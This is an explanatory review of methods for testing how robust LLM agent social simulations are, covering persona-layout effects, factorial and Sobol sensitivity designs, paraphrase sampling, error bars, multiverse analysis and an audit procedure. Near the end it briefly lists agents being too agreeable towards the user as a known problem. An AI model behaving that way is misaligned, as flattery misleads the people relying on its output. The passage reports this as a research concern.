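Ye and colleagues state that they have not established that the results in the GPT-5.2 column form a causal chain, in which the layout changes whom agents respond to and those choices then reshape the network. Such a chain would be hard to establish with their measures.

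Target agreement understates how similar the decisions were. When an agent posts or stays silent in both runs, it has no target in either, and the measure counts this as disagreement. In round one nobody has a post to respond to, so about one decision in 15 counts as disagreement regardless of persona. DeepSeek's 14.4 per cent may be partly due to its agents often writing their own posts. The study gives no agreement rate for two runs with the *same* persona. Those runs would differ too, since the model samples at random and each choice changes later feeds.

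Cross-group targeting and the same-group share are nearly the same measurement. If the share of interactions that go to another group rises by 5 percentage points, the share that stay within a group falls by 5 points. The two rows in the table therefore show almost equal and opposite changes, and cross-group targeting can't count as a local cause of the same-group share.

Assortativity adjusts the same-group share for how much each group sends and receives. For GPT-5.2, a 5-point fall in that share could lower assortativity by 0.194 on its own only if about 74 per cent of interactions would stay within a group by chance, which seems high for a network with five stances. The layout probably also changed which groups received attention, and so changed the level expected by chance. DeepSeek agents interacted more within their groups but assortativity did not rise, which is consistent with this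 explanation.

A replay could measure the direct effect of the layout. Researchers would take the saved prompts from the bulleted runs, change only the persona's layout and ask the model for each decision again. With identical feeds, differences beyond ordinary sampling variation would come from the layout. If the effect were larger in the full simulation, the additional effect would come from agents changing each other's feeds.

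### Equal choices, opposite effects

Testing agents one at a time can miss how they respond to each other. Zheng and colleagues, who built the REFLEX benchmark of classic social experiments, prove this with two people and two language-model agents.

Two players each choose 0 or 1 in two rounds and succeed if their second choices match. Each makes its first choice by tossing a fair coin, and player 1 repeats that choice in round two. In the control condition, player 2 can't see player 1's choice and also repeats its own, so they match half the time. In the treatment condition, player 2 sees player 1's first choice. If player 2 is a person, they copy it and the pair always matches, but if player 2 is a language-model agent, it picks the opposite and the pair never matches.

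Every player still chooses 1 half the time, in each round and each condition. Yet showing a partner's choice raises success by 50 points among people and lowers it by 50 points among agents. People and agents match only in how often they choose each option. A test that showed an agent a partner's choice and recorded the response would reveal the difference. Testing single agents can therefore work if the test includes the situations that interaction will create, although a long game may have too many to cover.

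The same researchers argue that small mismatches with human behaviour build up along the steps between a treatment and its outcome, an effect they call a bias cascade. They sorted their 30 experiments into four levels, based on the causal chain from treatment to outcome. At the lowest level, the treatment directly affects a single action. At the second, it acts through one reply or one change in the environment. The third involves group behaviour that accumulates over rounds. The fourth involves strategic expectations, the combination of what agents write, or behaviour passed down generations.

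Across 1,200 results from eight models, each additional level was associated with an effect about half a standard deviation less in line with the human result (−0.514, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −0.87 to −0.16). The decline was steeper, at −0.720 per level, when the model had correctly predicted the direction of the human effect beforehand, and there was no detectable decline when it had not. Experiments on networks, communication and collective intelligence had an average net directional score of 0.011, hardly better than guessing, compared with 0.533 for those on markets, reputation and labour.

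These results fit a cascade of biases, but accumulating noise could produce a similar pattern. Longer chains contain more random decisions, and Zheng and colleagues divide each effect by its variation within the experiment. Extra noise therefore lowers the standardised effect even if the average effect stays the same. The experiments also differ in subject, rules and outcome, so something other than chain length may make some of them harder. A stronger test would lengthen the chain within one experiment, for example by passing the same message through one, two or four agents before measuring its effect.

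### Is this a butterfly effect?

Ye and colleagues use "butterfly effect" for any small change that spreads through interaction, even if its effect shrinks as it spreads. The usual meaning is narrower and comes from the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's work on weather, in which a tiny disturbance eventually leads to a completely different state, a feature of chaos. In a chaotic system without randomness, two runs that start almost identically move apart exponentially until they differ as much as the system allows, and they do not settle into the same pattern again.

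A new persona is a different sort of change because the program inserts it into every prompt, which alters the agents' rule of behaviour throughout the run. A large effect from such a change means the system is sensitive to its rule, which can be true even of a very orderly system. The pair that never forgives is not chaotic, yet a 4-point change in each decision has a 46-point effect.

A bound that Itkin uses for approximation errors helps to show when repeated small changes can build up. Suppose the new prompt changes the group's state by at most $\varepsilon$ in one round, and the group's own dynamics multiply any existing difference by at most $L$. After $T$ rounds, the difference $e_T$ satisfies:

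$$e_T \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^T - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 0.8$, the difference never exceeds 0.05, however long the run. At $L = 1$ the formula becomes $\varepsilon T$, which gives an upper bound of 0.15 after 15 rounds. At $L = 1.2$ the upper bound after 15 rounds is 0.72. Because these are upper bounds, differences can grow rapidly when $L$ is above 1, but they don't have to.

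The majority-following group with $\beta = 1.1$ first enlarges small differences and then damps them. If all its agents update at once, a very small lead near an even split grows by about 10 per cent per update. Once the group has settled at 75/25, each update shrinks small deviations to about 83 per cent of their size. The even split is therefore a tipping point, where a slight early lead can decide which opinion wins, but the group is not chaotic, because groups that settle on the same side end up close together.

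The naming games of Flint and colleagues mostly behave in the same way. The researchers calculated whether a small deviation from full agreement grows or dies out in very large groups. For most models and word pairs, full agreement is stable on either word or only on the favoured one. The large Llama 3.1 groups that never settle on "less" or "more" would be a better place to look for chaos, although lasting disagreement is not evidence of it.

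Small disturbances may change the wording of a conversation much more readily than its outcome. In the debates that Shimao and Khern-am-nuai replayed, every disturbance they followed changed the later text, but few changed the chosen plan. To test whether a collective outcome is chaotic, researchers would have to disturb one prompt in one round, keep every random draw the same, and follow the difference for far more than the 10 or 15 rounds that Ye and colleagues simulated.

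## Designing a sensitivity analysis over many choices

A researcher who builds an agent society makes dozens of choices, and most of the experiments described so far varied only one or two at a time. Suppose a simulation involves twelve choices with two options each, such as writing the persona in prose or bullets, and the researcher wants results for four models with 30 runs per configuration. The design, or list of configurations to run, determines how many runs are needed and which effects the researcher can detect.

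### One change at a time

The usual design is to start from a baseline and change one choice at a time, restoring each before changing the next. With twelve choices, this takes 13 configurations, or 13 × 4 × 30 = 1,560 runs.

Ye and colleagues worked this way, as did Bin Tareaf (2026) in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which covers twelve open models, five games and 9,115 runs. Changing how the prompt presented the same information shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, and changing content or design did so in 56 of 111. In the worst case, reversing the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Most of the other 63 presentation changes may be harmless, but the study can't establish that. In the repeated games it compared ten runs with 30 baseline runs, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting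 a shift only if it is about as large as the standard deviation between runs.

Testing one change at a time also misses effects that appear only when two choices change together. Here is an invented example:

| Persona | Memory | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| prose | short | 90 |
| bullets | short | 85 |
| prose | long | 85 |
| bullets | long | 20 |

Starting from prose and short memory, each change alone costs 5 points, so a researcher would call the result fairly robust. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would give 80 per cent cooperation. The difference between the actual result and this prediction is the interaction:

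$$I = Y_{\text{both}} - (Y_{\text{base}} + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2) = 20 - (90 - 5 - 5) = -60$$

Such a collapse is plausible in a society near a tipping point, where each change moves it closer to that point. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) extends the formula to three prompt features, each with three options. With three features, the leftover also includes any interactions between pairs of features, so a large value doesn't show that all three are needed.

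Choices interact in real simulations too. In the runs of Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues, showing agents their own survey answers had no clear effect in societies of 64 or 256 agents, but in societies of 1,024 it raised the share of agents who joined the majority, among those who changed their minds, by 7.5 points. A researcher with a baseline of 64 agents would have dropped this choice from further testing.

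### Every combination, or a chosen fraction

A full factorial design runs every combination of options. Han and colleagues did this for their Prisoner's Dilemma, combining five models, ten penalty sizes, five languages and four persona pairings, with ten games for each combination and 10,000 games in total. Multiplying every penalty by the same number leaves the incentives unchanged, so game theory predicts no effect. Cooperation shifted anyway, in opposite directions for some models, and the average over the five models did not match any of them. The persona's effect also reversed between small and large penalties. Han and colleagues would have missed this if they had tested personas only at a single baseline penalty size.

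Ten-round games between two agents take little compute. A full factorial over the twelve choices has 2¹² = 4,096 configurations and needs 4,096 × 4 × 30 = 491,520 runs. At about 450 model calls per run, as in Ye and colleagues' social network, that comes to about 221 million calls.

Many of these runs are unnecessary, because in a factorial design every run provides information about every choice. Half of all runs use prose personas and half use bullets, so every run helps compare the two layouts, and the same is true of the other eleven choices. A researcher can therefore use far fewer runs per configuration, often only one or two.

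A fractional factorial design runs only a chosen subset of the possible combinations. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes a trial that tested six changes to the feedback given to hospital staff. Its organisers used 32 of the 64 combinations for logistical reasons and assigned 638 people across them.

Running only some of the combinations causes aliasing, which means that some effects can't be told apart. Suppose the researcher in the invented example adds a third choice, the order in which the prompt lists the two actions, and runs four of the eight combinations. Suppose also that the order has no effect.

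| Persona | Memory | Listed first | Cooperation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prose | short | Defect | 90 |
| bullets | short | Cooperate | 85 |
| prose | long | Cooperate | 85 |
| bullets | long | Defect | 20 |

Cooperation averages 55 per cent when "Defect" comes first and 85 per cent when "Cooperate" does. The interaction between persona and memory accounts for the whole 30-point difference, even though it looks like an effect of order.

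A design's resolution describes which effects it mixes together. *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions* (2025) explains that a resolution V design keeps all single effects and pairwise interactions separate from one another. A resolution IV design keeps single effects separate from pairwise interactions but mixes some of the pairwise interactions together. The four-run example has resolution III, so it mixes single effects with pairwise interactions.

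Standard tables include a resolution IV design that covers twelve two-option choices in 32 configurations. Running each configuration twice means each choice's effect comes from comparing 32 runs with the other 32, slightly more than in the one-at-a-time design, which compares 30 with 30. Testing four models this way takes 256 runs instead of 1,560.

A larger fractional factorial design, with 256 configurations, separates all 66 pairwise interactions from each other. Running each configuration once on each of four models takes 1,024 runs. Adding every pair of choices to the one-at-a-time design would bring its total to 9,480 runs, and it would still estimate the interactions less precisely.

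One-at-a-time testing measures the effect of bullets at the baseline, which is −5 points in the invented example, while a factorial measures the average effect over the other settings, which is −35 points. If a published claim concerns one configuration, the effect there still matters, so the researcher should run that configuration in addition to the fraction.

### Random sampling, Morris and Sobol

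Researchers can also draw configurations at random, as Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did. Their 595 runs were too few to cover every combination, but each option of a two-option choice still had nearly 300 runs. Random sampling is easy to use when choices have different numbers of options, but it doesn't guarantee that each option gets the same number of runs. Their fine-tuned models had between 92 and 169 runs each. Latin hypercube sampling, one of the methods that Hamis and colleagues recommend for classical models, prevents this imbalance for numerical parameters. It divides each parameter's range into as many equal intervals as there are samples and uses each interval once.

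Classical modellers call such methods global, because they vary all parameters over their whole ranges instead of around one baseline. In 1991, the statistician Max Morris proposed a global method that needs few runs. It starts at a random configuration and changes each parameter once, in random order, recording how much the outcome changes at each step. It repeats this from other starting points. If a parameter has a large average effect, it matters. If its effect varies a lot between starting points, the parameter interacts with others or acts non-linearly. Testing twelve choices from ten starting points takes 130 configurations per model.

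Morris screening usually averages the absolute changes in the outcome, so run-to-run variation alone can make a choice with no effect look important. Repeating each configuration 30 times solves this problem but raises the total to 15,600 runs for four models.

The mathematician Ilya Sobol's method divides up the variance of the outcome. Let every input vary at random. The first-order index of input $X_i$ is the share of the variance that it explains alone:

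$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_{X_i}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

The inner part, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_i]$, is the average outcome when $X_i$ is fixed and everything else varies. In the invented example with two choices, cooperation averages 87.5 per cent when the persona is written in prose and 52.5 per cent when it is written in bullets. The variance of these two averages is 306, and the variance of all four outcomes is 837.5. Dividing the first by the second gives the persona an index of 0.37. Memory has the same index, and the remaining 0.27 of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

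The total-effect index, which *SSRCA* (2025) uses for agent-based models, adds the effects of every interaction involving the input to its first-order index. Here the total is 0.63 for each choice. A total far above the first-order index is a sign that testing the input alone will mislead. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) found that interactions accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in a simulated ecosystem.

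According to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026), the number of model evaluations needed for Sobol indices is proportional to $r(p+2)$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $r$ the number of random samples. With twelve inputs and 1,000 samples, that is 14,000 runs per model. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) mentions a COVID-19 model in which analysing two to four parameters took more than 10,000 simulations. Running this many simulations is feasible for rule-based models but for few language-model societies.

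### What breaks when the input is text

Sobol's formula needs a probability distribution for each input. For an infection rate, a modeller might treat every value between 0.05 and 0.15 as equally likely. Nobody can write down such a distribution for all the ways of telling an agent to maximise its payoff, so a researcher has to choose a list of wordings. The resulting index measures how much wording matters within that list, so adding one eccentric wording can double the apparent importance of wording.

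Morris screening and Latin hypercube sampling are designed for numeric inputs, so they don't apply directly to prompt text. Morris screening normally divides the change in the outcome by the size of the change in the input, but switching a prompt from a paragraph to a table has no numeric size. Latin hypercube sampling normally divides each input's range into intervals. Prompt wordings have no range to divide, but a researcher can still use each wording equally often.

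The standard version of Sobol's method also assumes that inputs vary independently, but parts of a prompt often depend on each other. An instruction to "study the table below" makes no sense if the history is in prose, and the wording of a memory summary is irrelevant for agents without memory. Researchers have to exclude such combinations, which leaves gaps in the design and makes the shares of variance harder to interpret.

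Variance can still be divided among labelled options. For a balanced design, the $\eta^2$ that Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues reported estimates the first-order index, with run-to-run variation included in the denominator. It measures how much the options they tried mattered, and it would change if they had tried others.

### Paraphrases as a sample

It is better to treat paraphrases as a sample from the many prompts that other researchers could reasonably have written, because a single alternative wording gives little evidence about the effects of wording in general.

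The researcher first lists what must stay the same across variants. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires variants to keep the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. For an agent society, the list would also include the agent's goal and everything it knows.

The next step is to generate candidate prompts. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (2024) has a language model rephrase the original prompt. This is quick, but the new versions reflect one model's habits and probably stay close to the original. Asking several people and several models to write the instructions from the list alone should give a wider and more realistic sample. Judges who don't know the hypothesis can then reject candidates that change the meaning.

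All this has to happen before anyone sees an outcome, or the researcher may find reasons to discard inconvenient wordings. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents reanalysed 324 finance papers under a similar rule. An agent fixed the full list of alternative analyses before any agent estimated one, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper it was working on. A simulation team can get much the same protection by publishing a dated list of its prompts.

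Finally, the researcher reports the average outcome for each paraphrase. Reporting only the best and worst, as in the REFLEX benchmark, makes studies hard to compare, because the gap between them tends to widen as paraphrases are added. If outcomes are normally distributed, the expected gap is 2.3 standard deviations for five paraphrases, 3.1 for ten and 4.5 for fifty.

Some of the spread is also noise. If each paraphrase has $n$ runs, the variance of the paraphrase averages is expected to be:

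$$\sigma^2_{\text{paraphrase}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{n}$$

If each paraphrase is run ten times and the standard deviation between runs is 20 points, the paraphrase averages will have a standard deviation of about 6 points even if wording has no effect. Subtracting the variance expected from differences between runs (20²/10 = 40) from the observed variance of the averages gives an estimate of the variance due to wording.

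Three paraphrases are too few for a useful estimate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) simulated 200 studies of a judging model that always gives the same answer to the same phrasing. With three paraphrases per study, the estimated reliability ranged from 0.667 to 0.988 across the middle 90 per cent of studies. Ten paraphrases are better, but even under ideal conditions the true standard deviation could be from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

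### What the error bar covers

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, describe each result as the sum of an overall mean, a model effect, a prompt effect, an interaction between the two and random variation between runs:

$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \epsilon_{mpr}$$

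If models and paraphrases are both random samples, the average over $M$ models, $P$ paraphrases and $R$ runs of each combination has this variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{M}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{P}}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{MP}}{MP} + \frac{\sigma^2_{R}}{MPR}$$

Suppose a study uses 3 models, 10 paraphrases and 10 runs of each combination, 300 runs in all. The outcome is a cooperation rate between 0 and 1, and the variances are 0.04 for models, 0.01 for paraphrases, 0.02 for their interaction and 0.03 for runs. Then:

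$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{0.04}{3} + \frac{0.01}{10} + \frac{0.02}{30} + \frac{0.03}{300} \approx 0.0151$$

The standard error is the square root, about 0.12. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from having only three models.

If the researcher uses all 300 runs on one model and one prompt, the usual calculation includes only the variation between runs and gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.03/300} = 0.01$. That is correct for a claim about this model with this prompt, but the standard error for a claim about models and prompts in general is $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.0001}$, or about 0.26. The published error bar would be 26 times too small for the general claim, and running the simulation another thousand times would hardly change the true error.

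The same 300 runs can be spent in other ways:

| Models | Paraphrases | Runs of each combination | Standard error for a general claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 1 | 100 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 10 | 5 | 0.09 |

These figures assume that the variances are known. A researcher who has to estimate them from three models needs a much wider interval than the usual two standard errors. In this example, the interval is nearly ±0.5, which is almost as wide as the scale from 0 to 1.

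A general claim about models is hard to support with a few chosen ones, because they are not a random sample. Researchers pick them because they are popular, cheap or easy to access, and models from different companies learn from overlapping texts. It is also unclear what population they would represent, since it changes every month. Haase and colleagues nevertheless treat their twelve models as random, whereas Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually select them deliberately and don't want to generalise to all models.

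Treating the models as fixed seems the safer choice for most simulations. The claim then covers only the three named models, so the first term of the formula disappears and the standard error of their average falls to 0.04. But an average over models that behave differently may describe none of them, as in Han and colleagues' games, so a study should report each model's result separately. The standard error for one model, averaged over ten paraphrases with ten runs each, is about 0.06.

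The share of variance that a choice explains can differ between outcomes, even in the same experiment. Haase and colleagues asked twelve models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 answers to each. Prompts explained 36 per cent of the variance in the originality of the ideas, but 4 per cent in their number. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one, so the 36 per cent mostly reflects differences between prompting strategies rather than between paraphrases.

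Messing therefore recommends running a small pilot that crosses all the factors, then calculating which addition would reduce the error most. In an application to safety ratings, moving from one prompt and one judging model to three of each cut the standard error by 49 per cent but took nine times as many model calls. Going up to five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions took 120 times as many calls as the original design and gained only another 5 per cent. The choice of judge mattered most in that application and prompt wording barely mattered, but this may differ in other simulations, so a team would need to run its own pilot.

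### Multiverse analysis

Statisticians face a similar problem when they analyse data, because they have to decide which outliers to exclude and which variables to adjust for, and several options are usually defensible. In a multiverse analysis, they run every reasonable combination of these choices and report how the conclusion changes. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest, above a grid that marks the choices behind each one. Readers can see how many specifications support the claim and whether the exceptions share a particular choice.

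In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) drew such curves for simulated survey respondents. Cummins tested 252 configurations, which combined nine models with different temperatures or reasoning settings, amounts of demographic detail and ways of presenting the questions. The correlation between two attitude scales was 0.26 among 85 real people, but in the simulated data it ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 across configurations.

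Picking the configuration that best matches human data doesn't reliably solve the problem. Cummins chose one using half of the 85 people, and its correlation of 0.169 nearly matched their 0.165. For the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. With so few people, much of this mismatch may be noise in the human data. In a second study with 500 people, the chosen configuration continued to match the human data well.

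Cummins warns against assuming that these results carry over to simulations in which agents interact. Downes and colleagues tested one such simulation, the naming game, which they rebuilt on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They call their study a multiverse analysis and draw a specification curve, but they changed only one choice at a time, so the curve can't show how the choices affect each other. Their eight configurations took 160 runs, while all 96 combinations of the same options would have taken 1,920.

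Only one variant clearly changed the outcome, so the conclusion of the analysis depends heavily on whether that variant counts as a reasonable choice. The original study asks the model to predict a player's move as an outside observer. Downes and colleagues' variant tells the model that it *is* the player, and all 20 runs then settled on M, about three times faster than in the baseline. The variant shows what happens when someone misses a detail, but it isn't a defensible reading of the original paper because it contradicts an instruction there.

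A multiverse analysis also covers only the choices that somebody thought of. In Bin Tareaf's naming game, agents seemed to agree on a name without negotiation. Reading the transcripts suggested showing each agent the names in a different order, a change that was not on the original list. Agreement then took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. The agents had evidently relied on seeing the names in the same order.

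*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) suggests widening the list by giving the same data to many AI agents and collecting every analysis they try. But agents with opposing viewpoints favoured different analyses, so the resulting curve partly depends on which agents were used. Any specification curve also depends on which configurations are on the list, so if 80 per cent of them support a claim, that does not mean the claim has an 80 per cent probability of being true.

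### Cheaper routes and their risks

Researchers can save runs by working in stages. For the twelve choices, they might screen with the 256-run fraction and then run all 16 combinations of the four most influential choices, with ten runs each on four models. The two stages take 896 runs in total, well below 1,560. The second stage should use fresh runs for its estimates, because effects that stand out in a screen tend to be overestimated. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) follows this pattern for model training. It uses a 16-run screen of five factors only to find the effects of single factors, and confirms some of them later.

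Screening methods are efficient because they rely on assumptions. *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments* (2026) mostly tests ways of finding five important factors among 40 to 200 candidates, which works only if most candidates have no effect. Bin Tareaf's results make that plausible for changes in presentation but not for changes in design, half of which had an effect. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) assumes that two factors can interact only if each has an effect of its own. A method that assumes this would discard a persona that raises cooperation at high stakes and lowers it equally at low stakes, because the persona has no average effect.

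Sequential testing saves runs within a single comparison. The researcher runs a batch, checks the result and stops if the answer is clear. But each check adds another chance of a false positive. Five equally spaced checks at the 5 per cent level raise the overall risk to about 14 per cent, so the researcher has to set stricter thresholds in advance.

A surrogate is a fast statistical model fitted to a limited number of runs of the full simulation and then used in place of thousands more. In the simulated ecosystem, the surrogate predicted the outcome correctly in about 80 per cent of cases. Most of its mistakes were at the boundary between the predators surviving and dying out. A surrogate for an agent society with a tipping point would probably make similar mistakes near that point, where sensitivity matters most. Surrogates also need numbers as inputs, so Flint and colleagues, for example,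 would need a new table of probabilities for every new wording of their naming game.

Questioning single agents takes even less compute. Before running whole societies, Downes and colleagues gave the model invented histories and recorded which letter it chose. They compared how often it picked M after failing with M and then Q with how often it picked Q after failing with Q and then M. Addressing the model as the player shifted this measure towards Q more than any other variant did, but the societies run with that wording all settled on M. The test therefore correctly identified this wording as influential but gave the wrong direction for its effect.

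Deciding which choices to drop requires runs on the model that the study is about, because the choices that matter most can differ between models. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) tested prompts for a simple logical task and found that the most important feature of the prompt was different in every model shown. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of Ye and colleagues, a team that screened on DeepSeek to save money could have dropped the persona's layout, the choice that mattered most on Claude Haiku 4.5. Small models, which may cost a fraction as much per run, are still useful for finding bugs and testing the parser.

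## What a sensitive result can still support

Some claims about a collective outcome can hold even when the outcome changes with the prompt. Suppose about 60 per cent of agents repost misleading posts under one prompt and 35 per cent under another reasonable one. The simulation then doesn't support the claim that about 60 per cent of agents repost them, but it can still support the claim that warning labels reduce reposting, if they do so under both prompts.

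### Levels and directions

In this invented example, two simulations test a warning label under the same four prompts. Without the label, the same share of agents repost in both simulations, and every effect has a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 4 points.

| Prompt | Reposting without label (%) | Effect of label, simulation A (points) | Effect of label, simulation B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
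| 1 | 62 | −12 | −12 |
| 2 | 35 | −8 | +6 |
| 3 | 81 | −15 | −11 |
| 4 | 48 | −5 | +9 |

Neither simulation establishes how common reposting is, because the level ranges from 35 to 81 per cent. Simulation A still supports the claim that labels reduce reposting, by between a few points and about 15. In simulation B, the label reduces reposting under two prompts and increases it under the other two, so the average effect of −2 points does not describe the result under any of them.

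Rewording a prompt can change the size of a result but not its direction, or it can reverse the direction. The pricing agents of Fish and colleagues charged different prices under the two versions of their instructions, but both prices were above the competitive level, so the claim that the agents charge more than the competitive price still holds. In the social network of Ye and colleagues, switching from bulleted to prose personas made agents respond more often to other stance groups on two models and less often on the other two.

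Finding an effect in the same direction with four prompts is only modest evidence that other prompts would show it too. If one in four reasonable prompts reverses the effect, four prompts picked at random will still all show the same direction about 32 per cent of the time. A researcher would need 11 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that reverses it.

A shift in the level of cooperation can also hide the direction of a policy's effect. With the prose persona, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of moves, so a policy meant to encourage cooperation could add at most 1.8 percentage points. With the bulleted persona, it could add up to 77. The same policy could therefore look useless with the prose persona and effective with the bulleted one.

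### Thirteen things to vary

Ye and colleagues propose a procedure for matching claims to evidence. It starts from TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), a list of five dimensions of representation and eight of design.

| Group | Dimension | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Format | persona as prose, bullets or a table |
| | Order of instructions | "update your opinion, then reply" or the reverse |
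| | Wording and labels | agents called A and B, or Alice and Bob |
| | Presentation of context | history as a transcript or a bulleted summary |
| | Sequence of interaction | which agent speaks first |
| Design: agents | Model | family, size, temperature |
| | Agent specification | goals, ideology, demographics |
| | Internal state | how agents update their beliefs |
| | Memory | what agents keep and forget |
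| Design: interaction | Rules of interaction | who acts when, and which actions exist |
| | Interventions | timing and target of a moderator's warning |
| Design: society | Environment | network, feed, moderation rules |
| | Population | number and mix of agents |

The two halves of the list overlap in places. It treats cutting the history to the last three turns as a representation change, but limiting memory to the last few events as part of the design. The list also leaves out measurement, so an audit that followed it exactly would miss the decoding prompts that misled Ju and colleagues, or a survey question whose answers depend on which candidate comes first.

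Nobody can vary all thirteen dimensions in one study. In their earlier position paper, Ye and colleagues advise starting with the dimensions that the claimed mechanism depends on and trying several options for each. They also want evidence from several model families before anyone makes a claim about "LLM agents" in general.

### From an audit to a verdict

The second part of the procedure, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps:

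1. State the claim, its purpose and how far it should generalise. Define what has to survive: the presence of a pattern, the direction of an effect, or its size within a tolerance.
2. Map each planned change to TRAILS, and decide whether it is relevant to the phenomenon. A relevant change has a counterpart in human behaviour or social theory.
3. Register the changes before seeing any results, along with the models, the number of runs and the tolerance.
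4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect, and whether the claim survived.
5. Limit the claim to the conditions under which it held.

A claim is *robust* if it holds under every change tested and the tests have enough coverage and precision. It is *scope-limited* if it holds only under some of the relevant conditions, and *implementation-sensitive* if irrelevant choices such as persona layout substantially change the conclusion. It is *inconclusive* if the evidence is too limited or imprecise to tell. In the invented example, the claim that labels reduce reposting would be robust to the four prompts in simulation A and implementation-sensitive in simulation B, assuming the prompts differ only in irrelevant ways.

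The audit a result needs depends on the claim being made. For an exploratory result, Ye and colleagues ask only for a check that it doesn't come from a single prompt, seed or model. A claim about why something happens also needs tests of memory, interaction rules, environment and measurement. Claims meant to guide policy need the strictest audit, because readers may mistake simulated effects for predictions.

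Ye and colleagues then audit two of their own claims about GPT-5.2. The first is that agents cooperate stably in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They judge this claim implementation-sensitive because changing the persona layout, which they class as irrelevant, cut cooperation by 75 points. That drop would exceed any sensible tolerance. But they had not set a tolerance, so they could not say whether the 6-point effect of the history format would have mattered by itself. The verdict also applies only to GPT-5.2, and the same claim might well pass on DeepSeek.

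The other claim is that the social network produces an echo chamber. Persona layout changed stance assortativity by 0.194, but the verdict is inconclusive because Ye and colleagues had set no threshold for how much segregation counts as an echo chamber, so they could not tell whether any change had crossed it.

Results from their position paper show how much that definition matters. They simulated three networks, each starting with more links between like-minded agents than the last.

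| Like-minded links at the start | Interactions within a stance group (%) | Stance assortativity |
|---|---|---|
| Few | 46.2 | 0.142 |
| Some | 54.2 | 0.247 |
| Many | 53.8 | 0.287 |

If an echo chamber means that most interactions stay within a group, only the second and third networks have one, so the claim is limited in scope. If it means more contact within groups than chance would produce, all three networks have one. In the first network, 46 per cent of interactions stay within a group, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance.

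Persona layout could determine whether the result meets the stricter definition. Prose personas lowered the share of interactions within a group by 5.1 percentage points, and the same drop from 54.2 per cent would leave 49.1 per cent. Ye and colleagues could choose a definition now, but they would need new runs to test it, because they already know which definitions the existing data would satisfy.

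### Is moral framing noise or a real condition?

The second step of the card is the hardest, because the verdict can depend on whether a researcher classes a change as relevant. Ye and colleagues class the moral description of the Prisoner's Dilemma as relevant, so the 19-point rise in GPT-5.2's cooperation limits the scope of the claim and doesn't count as a defect.

People also respond to what a game is called. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross showed that players cooperated much more in a Prisoner's Dilemma called the Community Game than in the same game called the Wall Street Game. A simulation in which labels made no difference would fail to reproduce this effect.

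The argument against this is that the models disagree. On the other three models, the moral description changed cooperation by between −9 and +2 points. If people respond to it in one particular way, most of these models are wrong about it. A change can therefore be relevant even if the agents' response to it is an artefact, and only a comparison with people who read the same descriptions would show whether it is. The card has no separate rule for this case, so sensitivity to a relevant change normally narrows a claim, no matter how unlike people the agents are.

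A generous label can therefore make a weak claim pass, which is a strong reason to register the labels before the runs. When a label is disputed, researchers can also work out the verdict under each possible label. The dispute over moral framing doesn't change the verdict on stable cooperation, because the result for persona layout is enough to reject that claim. But someone could also dispute the label for persona layout, by arguing that the bulleted persona describes a more competitive character. The claim would then be scope-limited, with cooperation stable only among less competitive players.

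Feed size is another doubtful case, because Ye and colleagues call it irrelevant to echo chambers but also describe the content that agents see as a central component of echo-chamber models. The label hardly matters for GPT-5.2 in the latest experiment, where doubling the feed from five posts to ten changed assortativity by only 0.001. But an audit's findings, like those of other experiments, may not be repeatable. In the position paper five months earlier, the same doubling had raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277 on a model with the same name, a significant increase that lies outside the later 95 per cent interval. The results for activation probability changed the other way, from no significant effect to a clear one.

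### Four positions on what simulations can show

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the most optimistic position in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They list five problems: agents are less diverse than people, they are biased, they are too agreeable towards the user, their results may look right without coming from a human-like process, and they may not generalise to new situations. Anthis and colleagues consider all five tractable and suggest remedies such as building personas from interviews and reducing the influence of the training that turns models into assistants. They recommend cautious use now for exploratory work such as pilot studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives.

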